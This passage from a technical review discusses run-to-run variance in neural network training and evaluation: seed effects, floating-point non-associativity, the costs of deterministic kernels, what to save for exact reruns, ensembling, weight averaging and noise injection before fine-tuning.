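The search for settings is also random. Bouthillier and colleagues held the training seeds fixed and repeated each of three common search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. The choice of settings caused about as much variance in the final score as the initial weights did, and resampling the data caused more than either.

For models that write text, the settings used in testing need the same care. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. The researchers recommend finding the best temperature for each model, keeping it the same across tasks, and testing all models with identical hardware and software.

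Comparing many methods also makes it more likely that one will win by chance. If a paper makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no method is better, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will look significant. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

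### When many runs cost too much

The main objection to requiring many runs is the cost. If every comparison needed 36 runs per method, only the richest laboratories could afford to make one. Even the MultiBERTs, which are tiny by current standards, each took days to pretrain. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* notes that repeating runs with new seeds is uncommon in pretraining comparisons at its scale, and cites two recent comparisons that used a single run per method, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

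Bouthillier and colleagues looked for a cheaper design. Ideally, every repetition would include its own search for settings, but 100 such repetitions took 1,070 hours. Searching once and then repeating only the training took 21 hours, about a fiftieth of the time. The drawback is that all the runs share the luck of that one search. If their scores have variance V and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over k runs is

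V/k + (k − 1)/k × ρV

The second term doesn't vanish as k grows. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging any number of the lower-compute runs is no more precise than averaging ten full repetitions.

Varying everything else lowers the correlation without extra computation. When only the initial weights changed, as in most researchers' experiments, 100 runs were worth at most about two full repetitions. When the data order, the split into training and test data and every other random choice also changed, 100 runs were worth between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. The two BERT tasks always started from the same checkpoint, so their results leave out variation from pretraining.

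Researchers can use families of released checkpoints, such as the MultiBERTs, instead of pretraining their own models. Fine-tuning can take little compute. The subliminal-learning study's runs, about 1,100 in total, took 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, including data generation and testing, or less than half an hour each.

When researchers can repeat only a few experiments, repeats are most useful for the result that matters most. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a trillion tokens on their 3-billion-parameter models and couldn't repeat every experiment, so they repeated the one their conclusions relied on most. It had also shown the largest gain at that size, and the largest of several noisy gains usually shrinks when the experiment is repeated. Here the two new seeds gave gains of 1.9 and 1.7 points, close to the original 1.9.

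Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise repeating the baseline before testing any changes to it. Two extra runs are too few to measure the spread well, but they would have been enough to show that differences of a few points between single runs meant little, before the two researchers built five more data sets to pursue such differences.

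## Can fine-tuning be made repeatable, or the spread made smaller?

Engineers can make a fine-tuning run repeat exactly, though this usually makes it slower. Exact repetition doesn't reduce the spread, because a run with a new seed will differ from the first as much as before. Reducing the spread takes a better recipe or a combination of several runs.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

A seed fixes the random choices in training but not the rounding. Near 100 million (10⁸), neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the order of a sum can change its result:

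(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should equal −99,999,999. The nearest number that the format can hold is −10⁸, so the 1 disappears.

Parallel sums are a common reason the order of addition changes during training. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small processors, and in the fastest method each one adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in language models mainly to the gradients of attention, the part of a network that relates each token to the others. Software may also choose a different routine for the same operation on another chip or with another batch size. Splitting a batch into different groups changes the order too, as in Feng and colleagues' failure-disclosure experiments.

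Even the order of examples within a batch can matter. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on TPUs, Google chips that run a given program the same way every time. In one test, a single batch held all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so every run added up the same gradients and only their order varied. The trained networks still made different predictions.

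### How much rounding matters

In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs with fixed seeds and 2.7 points across runs with different seeds. The variance with fixed seeds, which came from rounding alone, was about 55% of the variance with different seeds.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the effects of rounding and random seeds separately. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 14.68% of ImageNet predictions when only rounding varied, and on 14.89% when only the seeds varied. The spread in accuracy was no more than 0.1 points in either case. Fixing the seeds but not the arithmetic therefore left nearly all the disagreement, as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiments would predict.

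Zhuang and colleagues also warn that accuracy on single classes varies much more than overall accuracy, up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100. Much of this is because each class has only 100 of the 10,000 test images. If errors were independent, the spread for a single class would be about ten times the overall spread, and the largest of the 100 class spreads would be higher still.

In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times to sort scientific papers by subject. The order of addition could vary in only one operation, and training lasted ten passes through the data. All 1,000 runs ended with different weights but similar losses. The AQLoRA runs showed that rounding can matter about as much as the seed in fine-tuning.

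### Fixing the order of addition

The simplest remedy is to make the processors add their shares in a fixed order, but then some of them have to wait. FlashAttention-3, a widely used routine for attention, has a mode that does this. Qiang and colleagues rearranged its work so that the processors start on different pieces of data and rarely need to update the same total at once. This made the fixed-order gradient calculation up to 1.28 times faster. The newer FlashAttention-4 loses less speed from using a fixed order, according to *FoldAttention* (2026).

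The Chinese AI company DeepSeek took another approach in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where each processor stores its partial sums separately and a final step adds them in a fixed order. DeepSeek built such routines for pretraining, later training and everyday use, and says they cause minimal loss of speed.

Getting the same bits from different kinds of hardware is harder. *Verde* (2025) presents RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of operations across chips. At first, it supported only one graphics processor per machine. *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses a later version to pretrain a language model from start to finish. The release includes the data and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun any step on ordinary hardware and check the result. However, the matrix multiplications ran several times slower than with standard software, partly because training also used 8-bit arithmetic.

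Reinforcement learning has an additional problem because it usually uses one program to generate the model's answers and another to train on them. If the two programs round differently, they give the same token slightly different probabilities, so the training update is computed from slightly inaccurate values. The program that generates answers may also round differently when other requests share the batch. Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified changing batch sizes as the main reason the same request can get different outputs.

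Batch-invariant routines remove this dependence. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends them to different numbers of graphics processors and makes the training and inference programs agree bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the slowdown from two early versions, and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster one.

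The table converts the published costs to a common measure, the time taken relative to the ordinary software.

| What repeats exactly | Source | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Training of ten common image networks on a V100 processor | Zhuang and colleagues | 1.01–1.85 |
| Training of an image network with large filters on an older P100 | Zhuang and colleagues | 7.5 |
| Training of a small graph network | Shanmugavelu and colleagues | 2.7 |
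| Attention gradients, FlashAttention-3 | Qiang and colleagues | up to 1.6 |
| Attention gradients, FlashAttention-4 | *FoldAttention* | up to 1.3 |
| Training of DistilBERT across different hardware | *Verde* | 4 on some machines |
| Text generation, first batch-invariant version | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | 1.6 |
| Text generation, improved version in SGLang | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | 1.3 |
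| Text generation, Detent | Xin and colleagues | 1.04–1.17 |

The attention rows cover only one part of training. If attention gradients take up a fifth of the time in each training step, making them 1.6 times slower lengthens the step by about 12%.

Matching the arithmetic can also improve training itself. Xin and colleagues made the training program compute the same probabilities as the program that wrote the answers. Removing the mismatch between the two programs kept reinforcement learning stable, while the standard run collapsed.

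### What to save for an exact rerun

An exact rerun needs all of the following:

- the pretrained weights at their original precision, and the starting values of any new output layer or adapter
- the training examples in their original order, and the code that turns them into tokens
- every training setting, including the way the software splits each batch
- the state of every random-number generator, since Python, NumPy, PyTorch and the data loader may each have their own
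- the software versions, the model and number of chips, and the settings that select fixed-order routines

Resuming an interrupted run also requires restoring Adam's two running averages, its step count, and the positions in the data and the learning-rate schedule. If the gradients for a weight are mostly noise, a typical step moves the weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate once the averages have settled. If Adam is restarted with its averages at zero and the usual bias correction, the first step moves the weight by the full learning rate, more than four times as far.

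The order in which someone runs the code can matter as well. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) warns that fine-tuning in its notebook changes a model in place, so rerunning an earlier cell doesn't restore the earlier model. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also came to doubt PyTorch's documentation after they got an error when asking for a deterministic version of one operation.

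### A seed that missed the data shuffler

A random seed may control less of the training than its user thinks. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) fine-tuned a new layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and reported the spread of results over three seeds. Each seed set the starting weights and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. But a configuration error kept the seed from reaching the program that shuffled the data, so all three runs saw the 665,000 examples in the same order.

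Liu and Wu disclose the error in an appendix and give a one-line fix, reseeding all the random number generators just before training starts. They expect the corrected spreads to be modestly wider. Jordan's experiments suggest the same. In training runs of one pass over CIFAR-10, varying a single source of randomness gave 25–40% less variance than varying the initial weights, data order and image changes together.

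The averages may be a bigger problem than the spreads. If the shared data order happened to favor one method, it favored that method in all three runs, and adding more seeds wouldn't average out the advantage. Comparing the first few examples in each run would have revealed the error.

### Checking one run or testing a finding

If a run can be repeated exactly, an auditor can confirm that the published code and data produced the released model, and an engineer can replay a sudden jump in the loss to find its cause. Perturbation experiments also need exact repetition, because otherwise rounding differences would make the two copies of the model diverge even without a perturbation.

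Repeating a run exactly can't show whether a run with a different seed would agree. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had repeated only their lowest-scoring run, they would have got the same score every time and never learned that other seeds did much better. Repeated tests of one trained model also can't show how much scores vary between training runs. *WinDOM* (2026) tested one model three times, on different graphics processors, and got identical scores on two benchmarks of finding items on a computer screen. But when the model was trained with three different seeds, the scores ranged over 0.4 points on one benchmark and 0.6 on the other.

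Perfect agreement between runs can be misleading. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), five deterministic runs produced exactly the same learning curve, but that curve was less steady than the other groups' average curves, probably because averaging identical runs doesn't smooth out their fluctuations.

Deterministic software doesn't make a comparison of two methods more reliable. Changing the method changes the weights from the first step, and the two runs can then diverge as if they had different seeds. If each method is run only once, the difference in their results still reflects chance as well as the method.

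### Averaging the outputs of several runs

Some changes to the training procedure reduce the spread between runs. Adam's bias correction and longer training prevent many failed runs. Damping the optimiser or penalising drift can keep runs closer together, but sometimes lowers accuracy. Another option is to let the runs differ and combine them.

Averaging the predictions of several models, called ensembling, raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the image networks of Summers and Dinneen. Fine-tuned models may gain less because they share more of their mistakes. Averaging two models' probabilities can't change an answer they agree on. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so the ensemble can beat their average accuracy by at most half the rate at which they disagree. The RoBERTa runs on QNLI disagreed on 3.2% of questions, so an ensemble of two could gain at most 1.6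 points.

Ensembles also make individual answers more repeatable, though the effect depends on the question. Suppose each run answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 70%. Two single runs disagree 42% of the time. A majority vote of five runs is right 84% of the time, and two such groups of five disagree 27% of the time. With groups of 25, disagreement falls to about 3%. But if each run is right only half the time, voting doesn't help, and two groups still disagree half the time.

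If nearly every run makes the same mistake, the ensemble will make it too. Voting would not have helped the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues with passive sentences, which almost all of them got wrong. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation to train and use.

Differences between runs are most useful when a computer can check the answers. *Passport* (2022) describes 20 training runs of a model that writes mathematical proofs, all using the same code and data. The number of theorems proved varied by only 38, or 0.4% of the test set, but the resulting models differed much more in which theorems they proved. A user can try every model on each theorem and keep any proof that passes the checker, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time.

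### Averaging the weights

Averaging the models' weights instead of their predictions produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works only if their average lies in the same low-loss region as the models. In the one-weight example, the average of the two minima is x = 0, the top of the ridge. Two runs that both ended near x = 1 could be averaged safely.

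If two models are in the same loss basin, and their weights are close enough that outputs change almost linearly between them, a model with their averaged weights gives nearly the same outputs as an ensemble of the two.

Fine-tuning from one checkpoint often satisfies the first condition, as it did for the image models of Neyshabur and colleagues. But Juneja and colleagues found two groups of BERT models, and averaging a model from one group with a model from the other would work badly. Kwok and colleagues point out that similar internal activity doesn't guarantee that averaging will work, because two networks can compute similar things with their units in a different order. The practical test is to measure the loss of the averaged model.

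Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned image models from one checkpoint with many different settings, then averaged the models' weights. They added a model to the average only if it didn't lower accuracy on held-out data. With CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, the averaged model scored 0.7 points higher on ImageNet than the best single run. Gains on text classification were smaller. The method still requires training all the models, so it saves computation only when people run the averaged model.

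Averaging the factors B and A of low-rank adapters separately can remove a change that the adapters share. Suppose one adapter has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = −1 and A = −1. Both make the same change to the model, since BA = 1 in each case, but the average of B and the average of A are both zero, so the averaged adapter makes no change. Averaging the products BA avoids this problem, although the result may have a higher rank than either adapter.

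### Adding noise before fine-tuning

If small changes to the weights can lead to different models, some of those models might be better. Chuhan Wu and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyTune*, add random noise to every pretrained weight matrix W before fine-tuning:

W̃ = W + U(−λ/2, λ/2) × std(W)

U is a random number drawn separately for each weight, uniformly between the two limits, and std(W) is the standard deviation of the weights in the matrix. If λ is 0.15, a typical weight changes by about 4% of that standard deviation. The idea is that pretraining fits a model too closely to its original task, and a little noise loosens that fit. Wu and colleagues reported consistent gains for several language models on GLUE and XTREME, a multilingual benchmark.

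Springer and colleagues found that adding noise of a fixed size does more damage after longer pretraining, so an amount that was harmless for BERT might harm a model trained on trillions of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues retested stabilising methods, most lost their advantage once the baseline used a corrected optimiser. A fair test of added noise would need the same correction. It would also need about 140 runs of each method to detect a gain of half a point when the spread is 1.5 points.

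Adding noise is more likely to make the models in an ensemble diverse than to make separate runs agree. Kwok and colleagues suggest perturbing models during training or fine-tuning to diversify ensembles. But changing the data order already produces different models without damaging the pretrained weights, and noise strong enough to push runs into separate basins would rule out averaging their weights. Diversity may not require separate basins, since Kwok and colleagues cite evidence that models within one basin can be just as diverse.
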